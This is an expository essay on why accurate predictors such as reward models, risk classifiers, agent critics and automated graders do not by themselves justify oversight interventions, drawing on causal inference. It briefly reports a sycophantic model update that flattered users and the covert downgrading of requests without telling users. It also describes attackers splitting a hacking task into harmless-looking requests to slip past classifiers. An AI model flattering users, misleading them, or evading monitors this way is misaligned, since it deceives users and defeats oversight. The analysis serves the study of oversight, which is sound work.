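# When predictive accuracy does not justify intervention in AI oversight

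## Predictors, interventions and their effects

AI oversight means monitoring, grading and correcting AI systems during training and use. These systems produce far more output than anyone can read, so developers leave much of the work to predictors. A predictor is any learned function that outputs a score or a forecast, such as how good an answer is, how likely a request is to be misuse, or how likely a program is to fail at its task. An intervention is any action someone takes because of that output, such as blocking the request, interrupting the program, changing a model's weights or delaying a release.

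Developers mostly judge predictors by accuracy, or how well the scores match what happened. Someone deciding whether to intervene needs to know what the intervention would change, which even an accurate score may not show. This problem long predates AI oversight. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) gives the example of an algorithm that forecasts which heart-failure patients will die within five years. A past hospital stay may help predict death, but that is no reason to stop hospitalising people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes automated decision systems in courts, hospitals and schools, some of which fail to improve outcomes even though their models are accurate on their training data. Results in education are mixed. A data-driven advising scheme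 raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested weak effects or none.

### Three kinds of predictor

A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train another model (the trained model, from here on). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard recipe. People or automated graders compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers then fit a function r, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number, so that the two numbers yield the probability that the first answer wins:

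$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which dates from 1952, uses only the gap between two answers' scores to estimate the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the trained model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the trained model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each adjustment is an intervention. Best-of-N sampling is a lighter use of the reward model, in which the system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

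A risk classifier estimates the probability of a bad event. Anthropic runs such classifiers on every request to its general-access model Claude Fable 5, according to its help pages. When the biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch, Anthropic set the classifier to block almost all biology questions, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. In August 2026, it rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology reroutings in its tests, but a count of reroutings can't show how much misuse they prevent.

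Risk classifiers also monitor agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, with each run labelled as a success or failure. During a new run, this "critic" estimated the probability of failure, and the system intervened when the estimate exceeded 0.6. One version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, while another let the action stand and added a warning.

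A decision rule turns scores into interventions, for example "Interrupt when the score exceeds 0.6". Many papers call this rule a policy, a word that reinforcement learning researchers also use for the trained model. The rule is separate from the predictor, so raising the threshold to 0.9 changes which agents get interrupted without changing the classifier.

An automated evaluator grades outputs in place of a human judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model. In each session, one AI model probed the model under test, and a separate judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and reckless tool use. Such grades can delay a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations that preceded the model's broad release to OpenAI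 staff as a coding agent. In 2025, however, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it.

### What the accuracy measures measure

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score, and guessing yields 50%. Malik and colleagues made the test harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. The best model they list averaged 84.1% across six domains but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. They also warn that picking the top-scoring reward model does not ensure a good model after RLHF. One reason may be that accuracy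 treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no damage in training and some even help.

The standard measure for risk classifiers is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose three failed runs have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two successful runs have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Vasudev and colleagues built a critic that had an AUC of 0.936 on 1,372 samples from tasks not used in its training.

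AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, but a rule with a threshold of 0.6 would then never trigger an intervention. Calibration depends on the values of the scores. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of failure, about 70% do fail. Expected calibration error groups cases by score and averages the difference between the predicted and actual failure rates. This error was large, at 0.355, for the critic's forecasts about one agent, GLM-4.7. Temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability, reduced the error to 0.150. The constant for GLM-4.7 was 8.81, so a corrected score of 0.6 corresponds to an original score of about 0.97. The order of the cases and the AUC for that agent did not change, but the intervention rate fell by 71%.

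| Measure | Cases it uses | What counts as success | Guessing | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Pairs of answers already written | The preferred answer has the higher score | 50% | 100% |
| AUC | Finished runs or past requests, each with a good or bad label | The bad case has the higher score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calibration error | Finished cases in groups by score | Predicted and actual rates match | Varies | 0 |

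All three use observational data. Each answer or run has one label, which records what it was or how it ended, and nobody deliberately acted differently to see what effect that would have.

The same holds for agreement with people, the usual check on automated evaluators. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, compared its automated judge with blind human graders on 450 answers and found 93.11% agreement. Of the 31 disagreements, 22 were wrong answers that the judge had passed, the more worrying kind of error when deciding on a release. Raw agreement can also overstate an evaluator's reliability. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) examined an automated gate that decides whether a new version of a language-model application may ship. One of two human graders agreed with the gate on 63.3% of 60 cases, but their Cohen's kappa was zero, meaning they agreed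 no more often than expected by chance. The two human graders had a kappa of only 0.359 with each other, so part of the problem was the human standard.

All of these figures also depend on which cases were tested. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Anthropic likewise notes that its simulated scenarios do not follow the distribution of real deployments, and treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. A ranking of two models may still hold, but a release rule such as "ship if fewer than 1% of sessions go wrong" requires the error rate in real use, which neither test measures.

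### Two outcomes, only one of them visible

Statisticians describe the effect of an action in terms of potential outcomes. For a single agent run, let Y equal 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Y(1) is the outcome if the system interrupts the agent, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. The effect of the interruption on this run is Y(1) minus Y(0). A value of −1 means that the interruption prevented a failure, +1 means that it caused one, and 0 means that it made no difference. For a reward model, the comparison is between the trained model with the weight updates and the same model without them.

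No one can observe both outcomes for the same case. If the system interrupts the agent, researchers can only infer Y(0), and if it does not, they can only infer Y(1). Liu and colleagues call this by its traditional name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". The problem is slightly less severe for software, because researchers can restart an agent on the same task with and without the interruption. But language models' outputs are partly random, so two runs may differ by chance alone, and no one can rerun a public release. Researchers can, however, estimate an average effect over many cases, for instance by randomly choosing which runs to interrupt.

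Baseline risk is the probability of the bad outcome without intervention, E[Y(0) | X], where X is the set of features the predictor uses. The intervention's average effect on cases with the same features is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without it. People easily confuse the two because "who is most at risk?" sounds like "whom should we help?" Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, expect AI systems to make the same mistake. When asked who should receive a treatment, a system may recommend the people at highest risk, who are not necessarily those who would benefit most.

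Suppose agents fail on 90 of 100 hard tasks and 40 of 100 medium ones, and that interrupting them reduces failures to 88 and 25. The hard tasks have a higher baseline risk, but interruption prevents only two failures on them, compared with fifteen on the medium tasks. A perfectly calibrated classifier that interrupts agents when their predicted risk of failure exceeds 0.6 would interrupt them on the hard tasks but not on the medium ones.

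In this case the rule at least does no harm, but in others it could. Suppose 40 of 100 runs would fail if left alone, and a classifier flags all 40 along with 10 that would have succeeded. If interrupting the flagged runs rescues half of the failing ones and leaves the good ones intact, failures drop from 40 to 20. If it rescues only 2 and derails 8 of the 10 good runs, failures rise to 46. The log of uninterrupted runs is identical in both situations, and so is any accuracy figure computed from it, so more data of the same kind would not help. Sosa and Betancourt prove more generally that when two states of the world produce the same observations but differ in the quantity being estimated, no estimation method can converge on the right answer in both, however large the sample or the computer.

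### The central question

Before a predictor's score is allowed to trigger an action, someone must know how that action affects the cases it reaches, including those the predictor flags by mistake, and whether the evidence for those effects will still hold once the intervention rule is in force. Predictive accuracy alone is not enough. The critic with an AUC of 0.94 lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points when the researchers let it intervene.

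An accurate predictor can fail to justify intervention because it forecasts the wrong quantity. It may predict baseline risk when the decision depends on the intervention's effect, or an easily measured score when the decision depends on actual harm.

Earlier interventions may have distorted the data a predictor learns from. Liu and colleagues point out that a model fitted to all past data without accounting for these interventions mixes cases in which someone stepped in with cases in which no one did. If a firm has always stopped its agents just before they touch the payment system, its logs will show few losses from those runs, and a predictor trained on them will rate the runs as safe.

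Acting on a prediction may change the pattern the prediction relies on. A classifier may separate harmful requests from harmless ones very well until blocking starts, because blocking gives people with bad intentions a reason to reword their requests.

Using a predictor also affects the data it is later trained on, which researchers study as performative prediction. If a classifier's flags decide which conversations a human reviewer reads, the labels for its next round of training will come mostly from conversations it flagged.

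## Deciding whether a forecast is enough or an effect must be known

Some decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) proposed a test for recognising them and introduced it with two people thinking about rain. One faces a drought and is considering paying for a rain dance, so they need to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. They need to know only the chance of rain, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

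The test applies to any payoff U that depends on an action a and an outcome Y. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

$$\frac{dU(a,Y)}{da} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial U}{\partial a}}_{\text{forecast term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial U}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}}_{\text{effect term}}$$

The forecast term is the value of the action with the outcome, Y, held fixed. An umbrella is worth more on a wet day, so calculating this term requires a forecast of Y. The effect term is how much the outcome matters multiplied by how much the action changes it, and estimating that change requires causal evidence. The umbrella's effect term is zero because carrying it doesn't change whether it rains. The rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so its forecast term is zero.

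Most oversight actions are yes-or-no choices. For these, the gain from acting splits exactly, using the potential outcomes Y(0) without the intervention and Y(1) with it:

$$U(1,Y(1)) - U(0,Y(0)) = \underbrace{U(1,Y(0)) - U(0,Y(0))}_{\text{forecast term}} + \underbrace{U(1,Y(1)) - U(1,Y(0))}_{\text{effect term}}$$

The forecast term requires only a forecast of Y(0), which a predictor of baseline risk provides. If the effect term is zero, any predictor with low error is enough, even if nobody knows why its features predict Y(0).

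Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so only patients who live long enough benefit. The researchers fitted a model with 3,305 variables from insurance claims to 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% did, according to the paper's table. (The text has 56%, but the lower number fits the claim that this group accounted for a tenth of all futile operations.) In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to eligible patients at lower risk avoided 10,512 futile operations but also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

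Even joint replacement, a standard example of a pure prediction problem, needed some causal reasoning before the forecast could be used. Calling it an umbrella problem assumes that the surgery does not itself change who dies. Surgery does kill some patients, so the researchers left out deaths in the first month. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might gain the most from a new joint. Signs of likely benefit, such as visits for joint pain and physical therapy, did not vary significantly with predicted mortality.

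A forecast is also enough when the effect term is known. Hernán and colleagues give the example of Go, where the rules determine what each move does to the board, so a program can play out the alternatives. Liu and colleagues discuss a Los Angeles programme that predicts who will become homeless and offers them cash. If the payment is large enough to prevent homelessness for nearly everyone who would otherwise face it, differences in its effect between people hardly matter, and the programme only has to identify who is at risk.

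### Discarding, interrupting and updating

Suppose a classifier scores a model's finished answer before any user sees it. Discarding the answer doesn't change its quality. If sending a bad answer is a loss of 10 units and having a person write a good replacement is a loss of 1, discarding is better whenever the chance of a bad answer exceeds 10%. Suppose instead that the same model writes the replacement, and that it answers this kind of prompt badly 20% of the time. The threshold then rises to 30%, because replacing the answer is now a loss of 1 unit plus an expected loss of 2 from the chance that the replacement is bad. In both cases the developer needs a calibrated forecast and a few known losses.

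Best-of-N sampling is similar because it selects among answers that already exist. Vasudev and colleagues note that such selection has given reliable gains and does not change the runs it chooses among. The argument weakens once people react to the decision, because the decision then affects what happens next. For example, a user who gets a refusal may reword the request.

Interrupting an agent changes the outcome that the critic forecasts. The developer needs to know Y(1), the outcome if the agent is interrupted, which a log of uninterrupted runs does not contain. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even a perfect forecast of failure would have raised success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points.

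Some ways of stopping an agent have a known effect. If an agent is about to send money to an unfamiliar account and the system holds the transfer, the money stays where it is. The remaining uncertainty is whether the transfer was fraudulent, and a forecast can address that. So the same forecast may justify holding a payment but not ordering the agent to go back a step and try again.

Deciding whether to update a model's weights depends mainly on knowing the update's effect because, apart from computing costs, an update matters only through the answers the trained model gives afterwards. A reward model's accuracy on existing answers does not establish what the updated model will write, which may include kinds of answer that nobody has rated. To learn the effect, developers have to make the update, or one much like it, and measure the result with something other than the reward model's score.

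### Highest risk or largest effect

When the effect is unknown, developers can still choose cases by baseline risk, and many organisations do. Liu and colleagues contrast two decision rules. With Y again equal to 1 for a failure, these are:

$$\text{Risk rule: intervene if } E[Y(0)\mid X] > t$$

$$\text{Effect rule: intervene if } E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X] > t$$

The effect rule compares the threshold t with the number of failures the intervention would prevent per case. The two rules can choose quite different cases, as the earlier example of hard and medium tasks showed. The choice matters more when capacity is limited. Suppose a system can intervene in only one of two groups of 100 agent runs:

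| Group | Failures if left alone | Failures with intervention | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The risk rule selects A and leaves 85 failures across both groups, while the effect rule selects B and leaves 70. Choosing between A and B by coin toss would leave 77.5 on average, so the risk rule does worse than chance even though its forecasts are exactly right.

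Something similar happened in a US programme for unemployed people. It scored claimants by how long they would probably stay on benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study of the programme in one state, whose prediction model was better than those of other states. But predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped claimants.

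Liu and colleagues' own analysis of Cook County, Illinois, is less clear-cut. For a time, the county used risk scores to recommend supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring before trial. The estimated reduction in missed court dates was somewhat larger for riskier defendants, which supports targeting by risk. But the reduction also differed considerably by race and was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants, so a single risk threshold did not select the defendants with the largest effects overall. Liu and colleagues caution that these estimates are too limited to settle policy, especially as the intervention is a form of surveillance.

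The same problem affects the choice of predictor. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows that when a provider chooses between models that flag people for outreach, relying on AUC or squared error alone is suboptimal.

### When the right order is enough

One reason to choose which runs to interrupt by their risk of failure is that risks are easier to estimate than the effects of interrupting. With 400 uninterrupted runs, a developer can estimate a failure rate near 50% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the developer instead interrupts 200 of the 400, the standard error of the difference in failure rates between the two groups is 5 points. That difference is also usually much smaller than the failure rate, so the error is larger relative to it. A developer who relies on noisy effect estimates may therefore choose worse cases to interrupt than one who relies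 on risk estimates.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that good decisions do not require accurate effect estimates. Suppose an intervention is worthwhile if it prevents more than 1 failure per 100 runs, and it actually prevents 5. An estimate of 20 leads to the right decision, even though it is much further from the truth than an estimate of 0.5, which leads to the wrong one. If there is only capacity to intervene in some cases, ranking them correctly by effect is enough, and a risk score can do this when risk and effect rise together.

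They extend the argument to biased data. If a small experiment on the same intervention gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 5, the estimate will fall below the threshold of 1, and so lead to the wrong decision, about 21% of the time. A large set of past records might underestimate the effect by 2 but have a standard error of only 1, which would lead to the wrong decision about 2% of the time. If the records underestimated the effect by 5, however, the decision would be wrong 84% of the time. The developer cannot tell from the records alone how far they underestimate the effect.

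Fernández-Loría and Provost tested risk ranking on data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown ads to a random 85% of about 14 million users. They trained one decision tree to estimate how much the ad raised each user's chance of converting (making a purchase or a similar response). They trained a second tree, using only users who had not seen the ad, to predict who would convert without it. The second tree had less than a sixth as much training data and did not model the ad's effect, yet it was better at finding the users whom the ad affected most. The features that predicted conversion also predicted the ad's effect, and conversion was easier to predict.

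Some researchers conclude that forecasts can be a reasonable substitute for effect estimates if outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the forecasts are used only to rank cases. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) cites several comparisons consistent with this. For instance, rules based on baseline risk were competitive when effects closely followed that risk or when samples were too small to estimate effects well.

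This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a developer must measure every effect precisely, but the developer still needs evidence that a particular risk score puts cases in the right order. The Criteo comparison could supply that evidence only because the company had withheld ads at random, and Fernández-Loría and Provost recommend experiments to evaluate decision rules. They also warn that risk scores have done badly in customer retention, where negative effects matter. The same could happen with interrupting agents, since an interruption can ruin a run that was going well. A ranking alone also does not show whether to intervene at all, because even the top-ranked case may not benefit.

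Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, treats causal inference as a special case of prediction. Predictors always estimate unobserved outcomes, so it is not unusual that the outcome under treatment, Y(1), is missing for untreated cases. The difficulty is that treated cases may differ from untreated ones, which makes them a biased sample. Machine learning already has tools for biased samples, such as giving more weight to under-represented cases. Fernández-Loría accepts that these tools assume unconfoundedness, meaning that treatment is as good as random among cases with the same recorded features, and overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated.

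This seems right as a description of the statistics, and it is useful to a developer who has records of both interrupted and uninterrupted runs. But the predictor then has to forecast outcomes both with and without an interruption. A critic trained only on uninterrupted runs does not meet the overlap condition, however well it forecasts failure.

### The argument from need

There is also a moral case for helping those at highest risk, even if others would benefit more. Liu and colleagues note that this fits common ideas about who deserves help. In the unemployment programme, for example, the people likely to spend longest on benefits may also be the worst off.

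Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make such judgements explicit by measuring social welfare as an average of people's benefits, each multiplied by a weight that the planner chooses. Equal weights are also a value judgement, so a rule that minimises the number of failures is not neutral.

In the example of groups A and B, suppose preventing a failure in A counts w times as much as preventing one in B. Group A is then the better choice if 5w exceeds 20, which means w must be greater than 4. For AI agents, the weight could reflect the severity of a failure. A developer might reasonably choose group A if its agents handle prescriptions and those in group B sort holiday photos.

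The argument from need can justify the weight, but the calculation still depends on the two effects, 5 and 20. If the intervention prevented no failures in group A, no weight would make it worthwhile, unless the help had value whether or not it improved the outcome. Someone might hold, for example, that a user in distress should get a reply from a person even if the reply changes nothing. That value comes directly from the action, so it belongs in the forecast term, and a good forecast of who is in distress would be enough. Liu and colleagues ask designers to defend such choices on moral grounds rather than assume that a risk rule is efficient.

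### When harm makes a predictor look better

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a predictor's AUC can rise because its use has made outcomes worse. A developer who wrongly relies on a risk score therefore cannot count on a later drop in accuracy to reveal the mistake.

In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy and, in this example, slow-growing ones do not, so the centre now treats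 only the patients who don't benefit.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. In an earlier version of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show that when a predictor has only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of those who died who had fast-growing ones. Under the old rule, which treats patients with fast-growing tumours, these are 70/110 and 60/90, which gives an AUC of 0.65. Under the new rule, which leaves those patients untreated, they are 70/90 and 80/110, so the AUC rises to 0.75 and the model appears to have improved, even though 20 more patients have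 died.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a predictor self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They call it harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new rule than under the old one. This definition of harm covers only the predicted outcome, so it leaves out side effects and costs.

The main result covers a deliberately simple setting. The predictor uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and the share of patients with that feature stays the same. Before deployment, either everyone receives the treatment or no one does. Afterwards, only the group with the higher score receives it. Treatment therefore changes for only one group, so any harm to that group is also harm on average.

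Under these assumptions, and as long as neither group's outcome is certain, a predictor is always self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and never self-fulfilling if treatment makes it less likely in both. Deployment is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefited or gives it to a group it hurts. None of these conditions depends on the predictor's accuracy on past data, so a high AUC before deployment does not rule out harm. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictors appeared without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

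Since only one group's outcomes change, a shift in the AUC shows whether the two groups have moved further apart or closer together. Anyone who also knows the earlier treatment can work out whether deployment helped:

| New rule | Earlier treatment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat those likely to have a good outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
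| Treat those likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat those likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row, and a new system that interrupts agents likely to fail belongs in the bottom one. Suppose groups A and B again have 60 and 30 failures per 100 runs, and the system interrupts only group A. The AUC is 0.65 before any interruptions. It falls to 0.63 if the interruptions reduce group A's failures to 55, and rises to 0.73 if they increase them to 75. A team that judged the system by its AUC would prefer the harmful version and might withdraw the helpful one, whose predictor van Amsterdam and colleagues would call "beneficial self-defeating".

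Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a predictor calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if its use did not change outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only for people on whom it had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after deployment. If nothing else has changed, the 20-point gap is the effect of withdrawing treatment. But a rule that raised survival to 60% would produce an equally large calibration error, so the size of the error alone does not show whether the rule helped or harmed patients. Retraining the model to predict 20% would remove the error but would not reduce the harm.

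These results do not transfer directly to a real critic, which produces many different scores and may interrupt the same run several times. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave continuous features, and earlier treatment that varied between patients, to future work. They offer their table for judging, after the fact, a predictor that someone deployed without a proper test, and do not recommend it for evaluating new predictors.

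A forecast can also seem right when acting on it changed how the outcome came about but not the outcome itself. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such cases "operative" prophecies and argues that all kinds of self-fulfilling prophecies hinder learning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would not find out. A developer has a similar problem if it logs every stopped run as a failure, because each stop then appears to confirm the forecast, even when the agent would have succeeded.

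Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise guidance from US and European medical regulators for focusing mostly on predictive performance after deployment. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment is more informative, but other changes during the same period can distort the comparison. They think the best test is to give randomly chosen caregivers access to the predictor and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

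## Checking what past records can show

Before running a randomised trial, a developer usually looks at the logs of a system that already intervenes. The developer can use those logs to estimate the effect of the interventions only if that effect is identified, meaning that it can be computed from this kind of data under stated assumptions.

Let A equal 1 if the system intervened in a case and 0 if it did not. As before, Y is the outcome and X the recorded features. The logs are enough if

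$$E[Y(a)\mid X] = E[Y\mid A=a,\,X]$$

The left side is what the failure rate would be if the system took action a in every case with features X. The right side is the failure rate in the cases with features X where it did take action a, which anyone with the logs can calculate. The usual conditions for treating the two as equal are consistency, no interference, overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

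### How each condition fails

Consistency means that the outcome in the log is the outcome of the action under study. It fails when the log records different actions under one label. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and told the user, but it hid other limits. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company withdrew a policy of covertly restricting the model's use for AI research. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, it also agreed to disclose downgrades that it had been making quietly. A user who knows about a downgrade may reword the request or go elsewhere, while one who doesn't know may rely on the weaker answer. By August, flagged requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. If a log marks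 all these cases "rerouted", the average outcome combines different interventions and may not describe any of them.

Interference occurs when acting on one case changes the outcome of another. Suppose an attacker splits a hacking task into ten harmless-looking requests and the system blocks the ninth. The first eight got full answers and led to no damage, so someone reading the log could conclude that answering them was safe, when it was the block on the ninth that prevented the damage. Anthropic cites attacks that run across many requests as one reason it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. In one of its internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could restart or rewind whenever the system blocked it. A developer can reduce the problem by treating a whole account or conversation as one case, although attackers can open several accounts.

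Overlap fails when one kind of case always gets the same action. For example, Fable 5's early logs could contain very little about what happens when the model answers biology questions, because Anthropic blocked almost all such questions at launch. Any fixed threshold creates the same gap. If a system blocks every request that scores above 0.6, its log has no examples of what happens when those requests are allowed.

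Unmeasured confounding occurs when whoever decides to intervene bases the decision on something that affects the outcome but isn't in the log. For example, suppose an engineer watches agents at work and interrupts 100 runs that look worrying on screen, which reduces the number that fail from 80 to 60. The engineer leaves alone another 100 runs that have the same recorded features but look fine, and 30 of those fail. In the log, interrupted runs fail twice as often as uninterrupted ones, even though interrupting prevented 20 failures.

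A developer can check overlap by counting cases, and can partly check consistency by finding out what each log entry meant in practice. No calculation on the log can rule out a missing confounder. To rule one out, the developer has to know who or what made each decision and what information they had.

### Risk scores from mixed records

Many developers only want a forecast of baseline risk from their logs and make no attempt to estimate an effect. They still need these conditions, because the failure rate in a log of past interventions is a blend:

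$$P(Y=1\mid X) = P(A=1\mid X)\,P(Y=1\mid A=1,X) + P(A=0\mid X)\,P(Y=1\mid A=0,X)$$

Liu and colleagues' earlier warning about fitting a model to all past data concerns this blend. Suppose engineers interrupted most agent runs that change a database and few that edit documents. To keep confounding out of the example, assume they chose at random which runs of each kind to interrupt.

| Kind of run | Runs | Share interrupted | Failure rate if left alone | Failure rate if interrupted | Failure rate in the log |
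|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 100 | 90% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Document edits | 100 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 19% |

The 15% for database runs is 0.9 × 10% plus 0.1 × 60%. A model fitted to this log would predict a lower risk for database runs than for document edits, and it would be perfectly calibrated on new data from the same process. If the developer then replaced the engineers with a rule that interrupts runs whose predicted risk exceeds 17%, the system would interrupt all the document edits and none of the database runs, and failures would rise from 34 to 70.

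Fitting the model only to uninterrupted runs gives the correct baseline risk of 60% for database changes, though from just ten runs. This estimate also depends on the engineers having chosen at random which runs to interrupt. If they had let the ten safest-looking database runs continue, and only two of those had failed, the estimate would be 20%.

### Selective labels and lenient judges

Sometimes an intervention prevents anyone from observing the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases that person, and judges do not release people at random. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

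*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the decision-maker let the case through. For a jailed defendant, Z is 0, so Y is 0 whatever Y\* would have been. If 0 also stands for "returned to court", a model trained on Y without accounting for Z will predict that the people judges always jail would always return to court. A developer who counts every blocked request as "no harm occurred" makes the same mistake.

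Each missing outcome can be estimated from released defendants with similar records, but the estimates may be biased if judges noticed something in the courtroom that the record omits. When that is possible, the 2026 paper derives only a range of answers, for particular error measures. To get a single answer, it assumes that labels are missing at random among people with the same recorded features, and that each kind of person has a real chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even if judges see nothing beyond the record. One reason is a lack of overlap, which means that judges never release some kinds of defendants, so there are no observed outcomes for those kinds to reweight.

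Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method, called contraction, that uses differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's records contain outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have jailed. Contraction starts with the defendants the lenient judge released and uses the algorithm to choose which of them to jail.

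Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 skip their hearing, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 skip theirs. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by predicted risk and removes the 20 with the highest risk. If 11 of those 20 skipped their hearing, then 7 of the remaining 70 did. The algorithm therefore matches the strict judge's release rate with 7 missed hearings instead of 12, and the court's records contain every outcome used in the calculation.

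The method can test only rules that are stricter than the most lenient judge, because nobody knows what the ten people that judge jailed would have done if released. The 7 missed hearings also depend on both the judge's choice of those ten people and the algorithm's choice of the next twenty to jail.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. They grouped judges by leniency and examined which additional defendants an algorithm would jail from the most lenient group's caseload. Chilton, in *Judges as Referees*, quotes their best-known estimates, that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without increasing jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Those figures rely on reranking all defendants, not just on comparing judges, so the researchers had to fill in outcomes for people whom judges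 had jailed, using released people with similar records. If judges jailed some defendants for good reasons that the records omit, the estimates are too optimistic.

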